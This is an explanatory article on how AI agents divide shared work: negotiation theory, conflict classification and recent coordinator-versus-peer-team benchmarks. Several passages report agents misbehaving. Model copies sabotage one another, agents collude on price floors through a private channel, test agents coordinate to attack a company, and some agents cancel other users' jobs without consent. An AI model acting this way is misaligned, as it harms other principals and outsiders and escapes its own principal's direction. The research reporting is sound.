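# How AI agents divide work by negotiation and avoid harming one another's goals

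## What it means to negotiate a division of work

An AI agent is a program that chooses and takes actions towards a goal, now often using a large language model to choose each step. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. When several agents work on the same files, calendar or budget, someone or something has to decide which agent does which job, and each agent's work can help or spoil the others'. Automated negotiation is the study of how programs can decide this by exchanging offers. Mechanism design, a closely related field, studies the rules for these exchanges. Both fields took much of their vocabulary from game theory, well before language models existed.

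For example, suppose two developers share the code for one program. One asks her agent to make a list sort without regard to capital letters, and the other asks his agent to add an option to sort the same list in descending order. Both requests require changing the same line of code, the one that sorts the list. An agent that has seen both requests can write a line that satisfies both. But if each agent has seen only one request, both may replace the line with versions that are correct on their own but conflict when someone combines them.

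*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of 155 pairs of requests. Of these pairs, 85 are contradictory, meaning that the separate solutions break each other even though a joint solution exists. A single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests in 62% of the contradictory pairs. Two agents working at the same time, each unaware of the other, did so in 16%. Each agent's code generally passed the tests for its own request, so most of the drop came from combining the two agents' code. The researchers discarded any contradictory pair whose reference solutions a routine merge could combine, so the 16% does not show how often agents clash in ordinary projects.

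The sorting requests are compatible, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) sets up a case where the requests can't all be met. Between 4 and 16 researchers each send an agent to run a queue of jobs overnight, and the agents share a budget of tokens (the units in which providers meter the use of a language model) that is smaller than total demand. The agents have to work out which jobs will not run.

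### One designer or many

A central planner would have dealt with the sorting clash easily. Many agent systems have one principal, one goal and a planner that divides the goal into parts that fit together. In *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) call this distributed problem solving. They distinguish it from multiagent systems, in which the agents come from different designers and nobody can set the preferences of all of them. In their example, computers at the telephone companies AT&T and MCI exchange messages to balance their traffic, and each works to further its own company's interest.

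Suppose someone proves that a network runs best if every agent reports its traffic honestly. A designer who controls all the agents can program them all to be honest. If the agents have separate designers, the proof isn't enough, because one company may do better still by building an agent that exaggerates while the others stay honest. No designer can program the others' agents, so they need rules of interaction under which each designer, acting only in its own interest, would still build an honest agent. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this the need for "indirect incentives", and they call an arrangement stable when no designer gains by departing from the agreed strategy.

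They also warn that an outside observer cannot always tell which kind a system is, because a single designer may make its agents compete on purpose. Language models blur the distinction further. Thousands of principals can now rent the same model, so one developer shapes the dispositions of all their agents at design time, which the 1996 definition rules out. But sharing a model does not give the agents a shared goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one model were told to rewrite the same software in three different languages and began to sabotage one another. How the conflict ended varied a great deal from model to model, so dispositions do matter. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that even if every agent is faithful to its own principal,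 conflict remains possible as long as the principals' interests diverge.

### The parts of a deal

Zlotkin and Rosenschein explain their terms with an example about parents driving children to school, adapted here with invented numbers. Ruth has one child at the north school and one at the south school. Her neighbour Sam has a child at each of these and a third at the east school. A *task* is an indivisible job, here the delivery of one child. The *cost* of a set of tasks is whatever it takes to carry them all out, here measured in minutes of driving. A return trip takes 30 minutes to the north school, 20 to the south and 40 to the east, and taking a second child on the same trip adds no time. If each parent drives only their own children, Ruth drives for 50 minutes and Sam for 90.

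A *deal* is a proposed division of the tasks that gets every child to school. If Ruth and Sam fail to agree, each drives their own children, and this fallback is the *conflict deal*. The name is a technical one and implies no quarrel. An agent's *utility* from a deal is the cost of doing its own tasks alone minus the cost of its part of the deal. In symbols, if agent $k$ starts with the tasks $T_k$ and the deal gives it $D_k$, then

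$$u_k = c(T_k) - c(D_k),$$

so the conflict deal is worth zero to everybody.

| Deal | Ruth's utility | Sam's utility | Individually rational | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each drives their own (conflict deal) | 50 − 50 = 0 | 90 − 90 = 0 | yes | no |
| Ruth north; Sam south and east | 50 − 30 = 20 | 90 − 60 = 30 | yes | yes |
| Ruth north; Sam north, south and east | 50 − 30 = 20 | 90 − 90 = 0 | yes | no |
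| Ruth drives everyone | 50 − 90 = −40 | 90 − 0 = 90 | no | yes |

A deal is *individually rational* if it leaves no agent worse off than the conflict deal. Ruth would refuse to drive everyone because she does better under the conflict deal. A deal is *Pareto optimal* if no other deal would help one agent without hurting another. The deal in which both cars go north fails this test, since Sam could drop that trip without hurting Ruth. The deal in which Ruth drives everyone passes, because any deal that saves Ruth minutes gives Sam more, so a Pareto optimal deal can still be one that an agent would refuse.

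Several deals can pass both tests. If Ruth takes the south school and Sam the north and east, their utilities are 30 and 20 instead of 20 and 30. Both deals save them 50 minutes in total, so they only have to bargain over who gets the larger share.

A *mechanism* is the set of public rules that turns the agents' messages into an allocation, which assigns every task to an agent, and sometimes also into payments. For example, the rules might have Ruth and Sam take turns proposing a timetable until one of them accepts the other's proposal or gives up. These rules don't specify what Sam should propose first. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare the rules to those of chess and an agent's strategy to how a player chooses moves. They count a recommended strategy as part of the mechanism, whereas game theorists usually use the term for the rules alone.

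### Interference as a quantity

The school run is a friendly example. Sam's existence cannot lengthen Ruth's drive, and at worst the two ignore each other. Zlotkin and Rosenschein build this assumption into the problems that they treat most fully, and in a shared codebase it fails. So the theory of deals needs a companion measure, for what one agent's activity does to another's goal. Write $g_i$ for the goal of agent $i$. The interference of agent $j$ with agent $i$ is

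$$I_{j \to i} = c_i(g_i \mid j \text{ acts}) - c_i(g_i \mid j \text{ absent}).$$

Interference is harmful when positive and helpful when negative. Suppose the agent with the capital-letters request needs 10 minutes when it works alone and 25 when another agent keeps rewriting the same line, so the interference is 15 minutes. If the other agent had already written a sorting routine that the first could reuse, the job might have taken 6 minutes, and the interference would be −4 minutes. If the other agent makes the goal impossible, for example by using up the last of a token budget, the time needed has no upper limit, and neither does the harm.

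The formula does not take intention into account. Barnes, Ekárt and Lewis (2019), in *Social Action in Socially Situated Agents*, note that the mere presence of a second system in a shared world can interfere with how the first achieves its goals. An earlier paper, *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, defines interference and dependence before discussing kinds of coordination. The measure also depends on which agent is affected, since an agent that rewrites a line may lose nothing while the other loses 15 minutes.

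Applying the formula requires knowing what would have happened without agent $j$, which nobody observes directly outside an experiment. In the token-budget case, Paliskara and colleagues run this as a control, with a single agent serving a single user and no competition for the budget. With more than two agents, the pairwise figures can be misleading. If an agent needs 4 units from a budget of 10, either of two other agents could use 5 units without harming it, but if both do, nothing is left for the first agent.

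Interference and utility also have different baselines. Utility compares a deal with the conflict deal, in which the other agent is still rewriting the line, while interference compares the present state with a world in which the other agent is absent. Suppose the two coding agents agree on a plan that lets the first finish in 14 minutes. It would need 25 minutes without an agreement, so the plan saves it 11 minutes and it has good reason to accept. But it still takes 4 minutes longer than it would if the other agent were absent. An individually rational deal can therefore still harm an agent, and an assessor who checks only whether the agents accepted will miss that harm.

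### A cost table

Each drive takes the same time whether Ruth or Sam is driving. But a job often takes some agents more time or effort than others, because they have different tools or start from different places. In the following example, there are three agents and two tasks, and each agent can take at most one.

| Agent | Cost of task 1 | Cost of task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 9 |
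| C | 6 | 7 |

There are six ways to assign both tasks, with total costs of 6, 9, 9, 10, 11 and 15. The lowest total comes from giving task 1 to B and task 2 to A, at a cost of 3 each, and leaving C idle. A should not do task 1, even though it has the lowest cost for that task. Giving task 1 to A instead of B saves 1, but the best remaining choice for task 2 is then C at 7 instead of A at 3, which adds 4.

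A single designer who knows these numbers can simply choose the allocation with the lowest total cost. If A, B and C serve three different principals, the numbers are private, and that allocation gives A task 2 at a cost of 3 when it could have done task 1 for 2. Suppose a rule collects the reported costs and picks the lowest total. If A reports 7 for task 2 instead of 3, the rule assigns task 1 to A and task 2 to C. A's own cost falls from 3 to 2, but the true total rises from 6 to 9. B also has no reason to take on a cost of 3 for someone else's task unless a payment or a returned favour makes up for it.

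### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures in groups of agents by whether the agents' objectives match and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* is failure among agents that share an objective. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on a rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were old and the clash was built in, so the figures illustrate a mechanism but are weak evidence about real roads. Agents can also miscoordinate because they are too similar. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once to build a game together, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the code) with the same name. In *CooperBench*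 (2026), pairs of coding agents with a shared goal, running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded 25% of the time, around 50% lower than one agent that built both features.

*Conflict* is failure among agents whose objectives differ but leave room for mutual gain. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome in such a setting that is not Pareto optimal. This includes open hostility, like that of Anthropic's three rewriting agents, and also the morning when Ruth and Sam both drive north without arguing. The sorting clash is a borderline case. It counts as conflict under this definition because the two developers want different things, but neither would lose anything if the other succeeded, and they clash only out of ignorance.

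*Collusion* is cooperation that ought not to happen, usually at the expense of someone outside the group. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game, told each to maximise its own profit, and gave them a private channel. By the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. A price floor may be individually rational and even Pareto optimal by the tests in the school-run table, because those tests count only the agents who make the deal and leave out the customers.

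Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating, but they allow that conflict and collusion may get worse. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) argues that a remedy for one failure can worsen another. It followed an incident in which agents being tested at OpenAI coordinated through unintended channels to attack the company Hugging Face. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator was an important reason they deferred to other agents. If so, the deference that helps a team divide its work also makes it easier for a group to draw an agent away from its principal's task. Anderson thinks competitive training may instead produce agents that exploit one another and cling too hard to their goals.

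## Checking whether the agents' goals conflict

Whoever chooses how to allocate the work should first find out how the agents' goals affect one another. Rules that suit two parents sharing a school run may fail when one agent's success prevents the other's. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore classify problems by their *domain*, the environment in which the agents work, including the possible actions and their costs. They distinguish task oriented, state oriented and worth oriented domains.

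### Tasks, states and worths

In a *task oriented domain*, each agent has a list of jobs, and a deal moves jobs from one list to another. Each agent has everything it needs to finish its own list, and its work has no side effects on anyone else. The school run is an example, since Sam's driving doesn't hinder Ruth or incidentally get her child to school.

In a *state oriented domain*, each agent wants the world to end up in any one of a set of acceptable states, and actions can have side effects. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, give the example of a couple with one car. On a weekday, each would drive to work if the other did not exist, but whoever takes the car deprives the other of it. At the weekend, he wants to do carpentry in the garage, where the car is parked, and she wants to drive to a baseball game. Her leaving clears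 the garage for him, though she does not leave for his sake. Side effects make both harmful and helpful interference possible, which is why interference first appears in state oriented domains.

A small change in the setting can turn a task-oriented problem into a state-oriented one. Delivering containers to warehouses is task oriented as long as the warehouses have unlimited room. If each warehouse has a fixed capacity, one agent's container can take the last space that another agent needs, which makes the problem state oriented. The test is whether the agents rely on anything that can run out or that one of them can alter, as agents that edit the same files clearly do.

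In a *worth oriented domain*, each agent attaches a value to every final state instead of sorting states into acceptable and unacceptable. *Compromise in negotiation* (1996) introduces this so that agents can accept achieving part of a goal, and can bargain over how satisfied each will be as well as over who does what. In the example of the researchers whose agents share a token budget too small for all their jobs, the goals exclude one another if each agent's goal is to run its whole queue. But if each finished job has some value of its own, many ways of splitting the budget give everyone part of what they wanted. Since the conflict depends on how the goals are described, a designer who finds one should check whether the principals really meant their goals to be all or nothing.

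A designer can rewrite any task oriented problem as a state oriented one, and any state oriented problem as a worth oriented one. But Zlotkin and Rosenschein warn that a mechanism that is efficient and stable in a task oriented domain may lose both properties in a state oriented one.

### Cooperative, compromise and conflict encounters

An *encounter* is a starting state together with the agents' goals. Before classifying encounters, Zlotkin and Rosenschein need to change the measure of utility. The school-run measure uses the cost of working alone as its baseline. With side effects, every deal may cost an agent more than that, so by this measure the agent should refuse them all, even if nobody then achieves anything. They therefore replace the stand-alone cost with the *worth* $w_i$ of the goal, which is the highest cost that agent $i$ will accept to achieve it. Utility is then $w_i$ minus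 the cost of the agent's part of the deal.

With two agents, the encounter is

- *cooperative* if some deal that is both individually rational and Pareto optimal leaves both agents better off than achieving their goals alone;
- *compromise* if individually rational deals exist, but both agents would rather be alone in the world;
- *conflict* if no individually rational deal exists.

In a mixed case, one agent welcomes the presence of another who would prefer to be alone. If the husband drives his wife to her work and then goes on to his own, she doesn't have to drive, but he drives further than he would alone.

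In the paper's blocks example, a table has numbered slots. An agent can pick up or put down one block at a time, and each operation has a cost of 1. A white block stands in slot 1 and a black block in slot 2. In the compromise version, there are also two grey blocks in slot 3.

| Encounter | First agent's goal | Second agent's goal | Cost if alone | Cheapest joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | white alone in slot 2 | black alone in slot 1 | 4 each | 2 each |
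| Compromise | white in slot 2, on some block | black in slot 1, on some block | 2 each | 6 for one, 2 for the other |
| Conflict | white on black, in slot 2 | black on white, in slot 1 | 2 each | none |

In the cooperative version, an agent working alone would have to move the other block out of the way first. Two agents can lift both blocks at once and swap their positions, which saves each agent 2 operations.

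In the compromise version, the first agent working alone would put the white block on the black one, while the second would put black on white. Both can succeed only if white and black each rest on a grey block, which requires moving all four blocks, for a total of 8 operations. One agent lifts a block and holds it while the other rearranges the remaining three. If each agent values its goal at 5 operations and they toss a coin for the two roles, each expects to perform 4 operations, for a net gain of 1. Each would still prefer to be alone, where it would need only 2 operations.

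The conflict version has no solution at any price, because white cannot be on black while black is on white.

For two agents, Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove a simple test. An acceptable deal exists exactly when some joint plan $J$ achieves both goals and its two roles, costing $c_1(J)$ and $c_2(J)$, satisfy

$$w_1 + w_2 \ge c_1(J) + c_2(J) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(w_1, w_2) \ge \min(c_1(J), c_2(J)).$$

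The first condition requires the agents' goals to be worth at least as much in total as the joint plan costs. The second rules out cases like a plan with two roles costing 4 each, when the goals are worth 2 and 10. The combined worth of 12 covers the total cost of 8, but either role would cost the first agent more than its goal is worth. To see whether an encounter is cooperative or compromise for a particular agent, one lowers that agent's worth to its stand-alone cost and repeats the test. In the compromise version with worths of 5, this gives 2 + 5 = 7, which is less than the plan's cost of 8, so no deal is possible at the lowered worth and the agent is in a compromise encounter.

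The proof assumes that either agent can take either role at the same cost, and that agents care only about the average result of a coin toss. Agents with different tools, like A, B and C in the earlier cost table, don't meet the first assumption, so a designer has to check each assignment of roles separately for them.

An encounter can be a conflict for three reasons, each with a different remedy. First, there may be no state that satisfies both goals, as with the stacked blocks, so one of the goals has to change. Second, such a state may exist but the agents' actions cannot bring it about, in which case a new tool or a third agent might help. Third, the agents may be able to reach the state, but only with more effort than their goals are worth to them. The compromise version becomes this kind of conflict if each goal is worth only 3, and a larger budget would resolve it. Even when the goals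 stay incompatible, the agents may be able to agree on something, such as drawing lots to decide whose goal prevails. "Conflict" here describes the goals before anyone acts, whereas Hammond and colleagues use the word for a bad outcome.

### How costs combine

If the problem is task oriented, no agent's work can harm another agent, and the remaining question is how much the agents can save by regrouping their tasks. That depends on the cost function $c$, which gives the cost of any set of tasks. Zlotkin and Rosenschein define three classes of cost function, each contained in the one before.

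A cost function is *subadditive* if combining two sets of tasks never costs more than doing them separately:

$$c(X \cup Y) \le c(X) + c(Y).$$

Suppose two addresses lie on opposite sides of a post office, each at distance 1. A postman who must return to the office walks 2 to serve either address and 4 to serve both, which satisfies the condition. A driver who can stop after the last delivery travels 1 to serve either address but 3 to serve both, because he must pass the office again to reach the second. This breaks the condition, and one driver making both deliveries travels 1 unit farther than two drivers making one each.

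A cost function is *concave* if a new job never adds more to a long list than it would to a shorter list contained in it. For any $X \subseteq Y$ and any $Z$,

$$c(Y \cup Z) - c(Y) \le c(X \cup Z) - c(X).$$

For example, one agent needs the records of all female employees who earn over $50,000, and another needs those of all female employees with more than three children. Suppose extracting the female employees takes one database operation and each further selection takes another. Either query alone takes two operations, but an agent that already has the other query needs only one more. The postman's costs are subadditive but not concave. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example, a postman with four addresses has a round of length 6 that passes another mailbox, so a letter for that mailbox adds nothing. With two more addresses, the shortest round has length 7 and goes another way, and the same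 letter adds 2. A postman who offered to take the letter for free when he had only four addresses would be worse off for it after accepting the other two. With concave costs, the offer would stay safe because taking on more tasks never increases what another task adds.

A cost function is *modular* if only the overlap between the two sets matters:

$$c(X \cup Y) = c(X) + c(Y) - c(X \cap Y).$$

The school run is modular if the tasks are the schools to visit. Visiting Ruth's two schools takes 50 minutes, visiting Sam's three takes 90, and visiting the two they have in common takes 50, so visiting them all takes 50 + 90 − 50 = 90. If the tasks are the individual children, the costs are concave but not modular. Ruth's north-school child and Sam's take 30 minutes each and 30 together, but modularity would require 60 because the two tasks have no child in common. The class therefore depends partly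 on how the designer defines the tasks, and it affects whether an agent can gain by hiding or inventing tasks.

### Listing the interactions

Real agents' goals are seldom described in terms of blocks and slots, but a practical way to check them is to write down what each task needs, what it changes and what it assumes will stay true. In the following invented example, three agents work for different departments of a shop whose email provider allows 12,000 messages a day.

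| Task for today | Needs | Changes | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send every customer the newsletter | checked addresses; 10,000 emails | each customer's "last contacted" date | customer numbers stay the same |
| Merge duplicate customer records | a copy of the customer list | replaces the list and renumbers customers | nobody edits the list meanwhile |
| Remind customers with overdue bills, and spare them all other mail | checked addresses; 5,000 emails | each reminded customer's "last contacted" date | the bills are up to date |

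The designer then compares the entries:

1. Look for duplicated effort by finding the same preparation under two tasks. The newsletter agent and the billing agent both need checked addresses, so one of them can do the checking and pass on the result.
2. Look for contested resources by adding up the needs. The two mailings require 15,000 emails and the provider allows 12,000.
3. Look for undone effects by comparing changes with changes. If the records agent copied the list before the newsletter went out, its merged version will wipe out the new "last contacted" dates.
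4. Look for broken assumptions by comparing one task's changes with another's assumptions. If customers get new numbers halfway through the mailing, the newsletter agent may skip some of them and write to others twice.
5. Look for goals that exclude each other by comparing the final states. A customer with an overdue bill cannot both receive the newsletter and be spared it.

Running the records agent first fixes the undone effect and the broken assumption. It also stops the newsletter agent from sending emails to duplicates. No ordering resolves the conflict over customers with overdue bills, so the two departments will have to settle that themselves.

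A check for resource conflicts should cover the whole group as well as each pair of agents. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe three agents that share a resource only two can use at a time, such as a communication line. The agents need it for 2, 3 and 2 units of time. Any two could work without waiting, but when all three are present, one has to wait.

Planning researchers have named several of these relations. Zlotkin and Rosenschein use Gupta and Nau's term "deleted-condition interactions" for cases where one plan removes something another relies on, as when the husband takes the car. The opposite, as when the wife's trip empties the garage, is an "enabling-condition interaction", which von Martial (1990) called a "favor relation". A check for conflicts alone will miss these helpful interactions. *Usage Scenario*, by Cox and Durfee, outlines a service that checks agents' independently made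 plans for both conflicts and unexpected chances to cooperate.

Comparing every pair of tasks soon becomes laborious, because three tasks make 3 pairs but 20 make 190, and each task may have dozens of steps. Clement and Durfee (1999) worked on using top-down search to coordinate hierarchical plans, which break a goal into subgoals and those into steps. Shaw, Farwer and Bordini (2008) note in *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem* that Clement and Durfee used summary information about plans. In related work on single agents, each branch of the plan has a summary of its constraints, which helps the agent decide whether to commit to a new goal. In the shop, a summary might show only that the records agent uses the customer list. An agent that resizes photographs for the website does not use it, so nobody needs to compare the two plans step by step.

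### Learning when to cooperate

Some researchers train agents to recognise whether cooperation is worthwhile. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, paired a learning agent with an unfamiliar teammate in two simple grid worlds. In one, both agents had to stand on the same corner tile to earn a reward, and which corners gave a reward depended on the agent. An agent could also earn a smaller reward alone on the centre tile. In the other world, the agents collected apples, oranges and plums, some of which took two agents to pick. The teammate shared all, some or none of the learner's goals.

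The researchers looked for three mistakes: pursuing goals that bring no reward, pursuing joint goals that the teammate doesn't share, and passing up joint goals that the teammate shares. In the corner world, every method did well when at least some goals overlapped and much worse when none did. With no overlap, the right choice was the centre tile, but agents kept going to corners where nobody would join them. Agents trained with a general-purpose method that has no special handling of teammates chose correctly less than 30% of the time.

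The researchers' method, GRILL, learns which goal to pursue separately from how to pursue it. In the fruit world, it pursued worthwhile goals over 90% of the time at every degree of overlap and earned more than the other methods. But it could also cooperate too little, because when the teammate did share goals, it passed up joint opportunities slightly more often than the other methods did.

These were small trained agents with one teammate and a full view of the grid, so the percentages are weak evidence about language models. The researchers also gave every joint goal a higher reward than any solo goal. Overlap also differs from compatibility. The agents in the cooperative blocks encounter have no goal in common, yet each benefits from the other's presence. Two agents that both want the last 5,000 emails have the same goal but conflict.

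### Private and vague goals

Everything so far assumes that someone can see all the goals. If the goals are private, the check has to rely on what the agents declare, and an agent may gain by declaring false ones. Watching what an agent does can partly make up for the missing information. In the fruit world, the learner saw a noisy signal of its teammate's goals, and Taylor-Davies and colleagues tested a version of GRILL that also learned to predict the teammate's actions. This version earned 5.5% more than plain GRILL when the signal was fairly clear, 95.2% more when it was very noisy, and 142.6% more when there was no signal. In a shared workspace, however, an agent reveals its goal this way only after it has started work, when it may already have done some damage.

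Sometimes agents know each other's goals but not how much each goal is worth to the agent that holds it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of two cars at an intersection, where each driver can tell from the other's lane where the other wants to go, but not how much the other minds waiting. Without this information, agents may be unable to tell a compromise from a conflict, since the same blocks are a compromise encounter when each goal is worth 5 and a conflict when each is worth 3. Agents also have a reason to understate how much they value their goals, because the agent that values its goal more can end up doing more of the work. In the paper's own version of the compromise example, the goals are worth 3 and 6, and an even split of the gain leaves the first agent with an expected 2.5 operations and the second with 5.5.

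Vague goals cause a different problem. In a state oriented domain, a goal has to be a fixed set of states. This excludes a goal such as "make sure the other agent fails, whatever it wants", because the states that satisfy it depend on the other agent's goal. Requests to language-model agents are often vague in a more ordinary way. "Clean up the customer list" might mean merging duplicates, which helps the newsletter agent, or deleting everyone who hasn't bought anything for a year, which stops the newsletter from reaching every customer. A designer can run the check on each plausible reading. If the results differ, the designer can ask the principal which reading is right.

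Even a precise request may omit the detail that would reveal a conflict. In the sorting example, neither developer mentions the line of code that both agents will have to change, so the conflict can be found only by comparing the agents' planned edits.

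## Choosing who decides: a coordinator, a market or the agents themselves

Once a designer knows how the goals affect one another, someone has to divide the work. A *coordinator* is one agent that receives every principal's request and decides for all of them. In a *bidding process*, someone announces the tasks, the agents reply with prices or estimates, and the best bid wins. In a *peer team*, each principal keeps its own agent, no agent ranks above another, and the agents decide by talking to one another.

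In the shop example, the newsletter and billing agents need to send 15,000 emails but are allowed only 12,000. A coordinator would read both departments' requests and decide which customers to leave out. In a market, each agent would bid by stating what a block of emails was worth to its department. In a peer team, the two agents would message each other until they agreed or the allowance ran out.

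| | Coordinator | Bidding process | Peer team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where information sits | in one place | with each agent, apart from its bid | with each agent, apart from what it passes on |
| What principals must trust | the coordinator's judgement | the rules and whoever applies them | the other agents' word |
| What principals reveal | their requests and reasons | a price | whatever their agents say |
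| Communication among *n* agents | *n* requests to one decider | an announcement and up to *n* bids per task | up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 separate conversations |
| Single point of failure | the coordinator | whoever collects the bids | any agent that controls a shared step |

Four peers can form 6 pairs and sixteen can form 120, so the amount of talking grows quickly as agents are added. Bidding takes less communication and is more private, but a price leaves out a lot. The records agent could not tell from a price, for example, that the newsletter agent relies on customer numbers staying the same. A coordinator can spot that problem if both principals are willing to show it their plans. Two rival telephone companies balancing their traffic might refuse, especially if one of them owned the coordinator.

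### Coordinators against peer teams

Paliskara and colleagues tested coordinators and peer teams on the same requests. They also ran *silent teams*, in which each user has an agent but the agents cannot message one another. The 77 scenarios come from four environments: 25 with a shared token budget, 3 with a queue for merging code before a release, 24 in a clinic's booking office, and 25 with group orders and bookings. The researchers ran the agents on two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-5.6-sol) and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max, but report results in all four environments only for the Claude models. They plan to release all the scenarios except the three with the merge queue as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

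In the table below, the budget and merge-queue scores are the value of the finished work as a percentage of the value of the best feasible plan. The clinic score is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving a displaced patient unbooked. The group-order score is the share of runs that honoured one user's particular request.

| Environment | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Peer team, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 | Peer team, Sonnet 5 |
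|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, each patient gives all the facts | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
| Group orders | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

The coordinator wins every row, but for different reasons in different environments, and a remedy that worked in one sometimes did nothing in another.

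### When nobody sets priorities

In one of the budget scenarios, Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa have 92 overnight jobs that together need 288 million tokens, but their budget is 100 million. The jobs start on their own and take about 15 hours at the planned speed. If nobody intervenes, the budget runs out after a little over five hours, with every job about a third done. None will have produced anything by then, so the conflict deal is worth nothing to anyone.

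To do better, the agents have to cut someone's jobs. Nadia's 40 jobs supply the evidence for a launch review on Monday and need 72 million tokens. That leaves enough for five of Viktor's ten experiments, which need 5.4 million each. Omar calls his jobs routine, and Rosa says hers can wait until Friday. Each peer agent hears only its own user's account. All of them can see a dashboard of who is using how many tokens, but it doesn't show which jobs matter most.

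Teams that could not send messages reached only 7% of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Messaging helped, but many agents in the larger peer teams never did anything. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took at least one action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. Larger teams' lower scores were associated with low participation, late starts and especially tokens used on unfinished jobs. The coordinator won all 22 scenarios that had usable data with Opus 5, but only 18 of 25 with Qwen3.8-max.

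Other agents acted at their peers' expense by cancelling their jobs, since the rules let any agent cancel any job. Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models did this without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 agents and zero for Opus 5 agents. A Claude model judged consent from the transcripts, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, presumably because cancelling one job frees tokens for another that can finish. A designer who looked only at total value would therefore prefer agents that override other people's agents.

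The researchers then added a *team lead*, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that directed the others. In some runs only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Teams with either kind of lead did better than leaderless teams at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of resource, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not.

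This is surprising, because the coordinator had every user's request in front of it and the lead had to work through other agents. The lead's better instructions probably explain the difference. Its brief told it to put tokens where they did the most good, not to divide them equally just for the sake of equality, and to commit to a plan within fifteen minutes. The instruction on ranking added that giving a user nothing was a normal outcome. The coordinator's brief ended with "Do your best for everyone", which could easily lead an agent to keep too many jobs going. The experiment didn't test a coordinator with the lead's instructions, so it supports stating a priority rule but doesn't show that a lead with a team is the better structure. Provider errors also removed 121 of the 200 four-user runs for Sonnet 5 with the strongest version of the lead.

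The merge queue supports this explanation. Four users each want a code change merged before a release, and each change must first pass tests on a shared machine. In the hardest scenario, the four changes need 130 minutes of testing but only 105 are available, so the best plan drops the least valuable change. Averaged over the three scenarios, coordinators merged the more valuable of two changes first in 97–100% of pairs, while peer teams did so in 19–49%.

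Adding a lead agent with no guidance lowered the score in the hardest scenario from 65% to 38% for Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% for Sonnet 5. Anthropic also found that giving one agent in a swarm the title of chief executive, and telling the others to take assignments from it, did not improve the text-based games the swarm built.

Knowing the priorities helped teams in the merge queue. When every agent knew the release manager's order and the lead immediately dropped the last change, teams averaged 97% with both Claude models. In the hardest scenario, Opus 5 agents reached 97% without the lead, just by knowing the order. Sonnet 5 agents reached 67% that way, and 95% when they were also instructed to drop the last change. The same instruction lowered Opus 5 from 97% to 83%. These comparisons rest on five or fewer runs per scenario, and the teams again had help that the coordinator lacked, because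 it never received the order.

### When talking does not help

The clinic's calendar is full, so to get an urgent patient seen in time, an agent has to move a routine appointment, then rebook and notify the patient who lost it. There are 17 to 52 callers, each with their own agent. In half the scenarios, each urgent patient explains everything in one call. In the others, the facts arrive over two to five calls, possibly from different people.

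For example, Dennis takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and needs a blood test on the day he starts any medicine that interacts with it. Without a coordinator, one agent takes his call, which is only to move next week's routine test. More than an hour later, his daughter calls a different agent about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has given Dennis an antibiotic. Neither call sounds urgent by itself, but a coordinator that hears both can tell that Dennis may need a test sooner.

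When the facts were scattered, peer teams did worse than coordinators for all five models. The gap was widest for GPT-5.6-sol, whose peer teams scored 57% and coordinators 93%. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, those scores rose to 93% and 97%, and the gap for GPT-5.6-terra almost disappeared.

Missing information explains only part of this. In 47% of the cases where Sonnet 5's teams failed a scattered patient, some agent had all the facts by the end. For Opus 5's teams the figure was 80%, so the information had usually reached an agent that could have used it. Opus 5 agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine patient, while Sonnet 5 agents more often offered an alternative such as the waiting list.

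Agents can find it difficult to share facts even when they have no calendar to manage. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts that all four agents had pointed to the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among them. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

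However, agents sometimes do better without exchanging messages. On the clinic runs that both silent and talking teams completed, Opus 5's silent teams succeeded 81.0% of the time and its talking teams 69.5%. Qwen3.8-max also did better in silence, with 80.9% against 76.5%. GPT-5.6-terra was the only model that did worse without messages, and its silent agents often stopped replying altogether.

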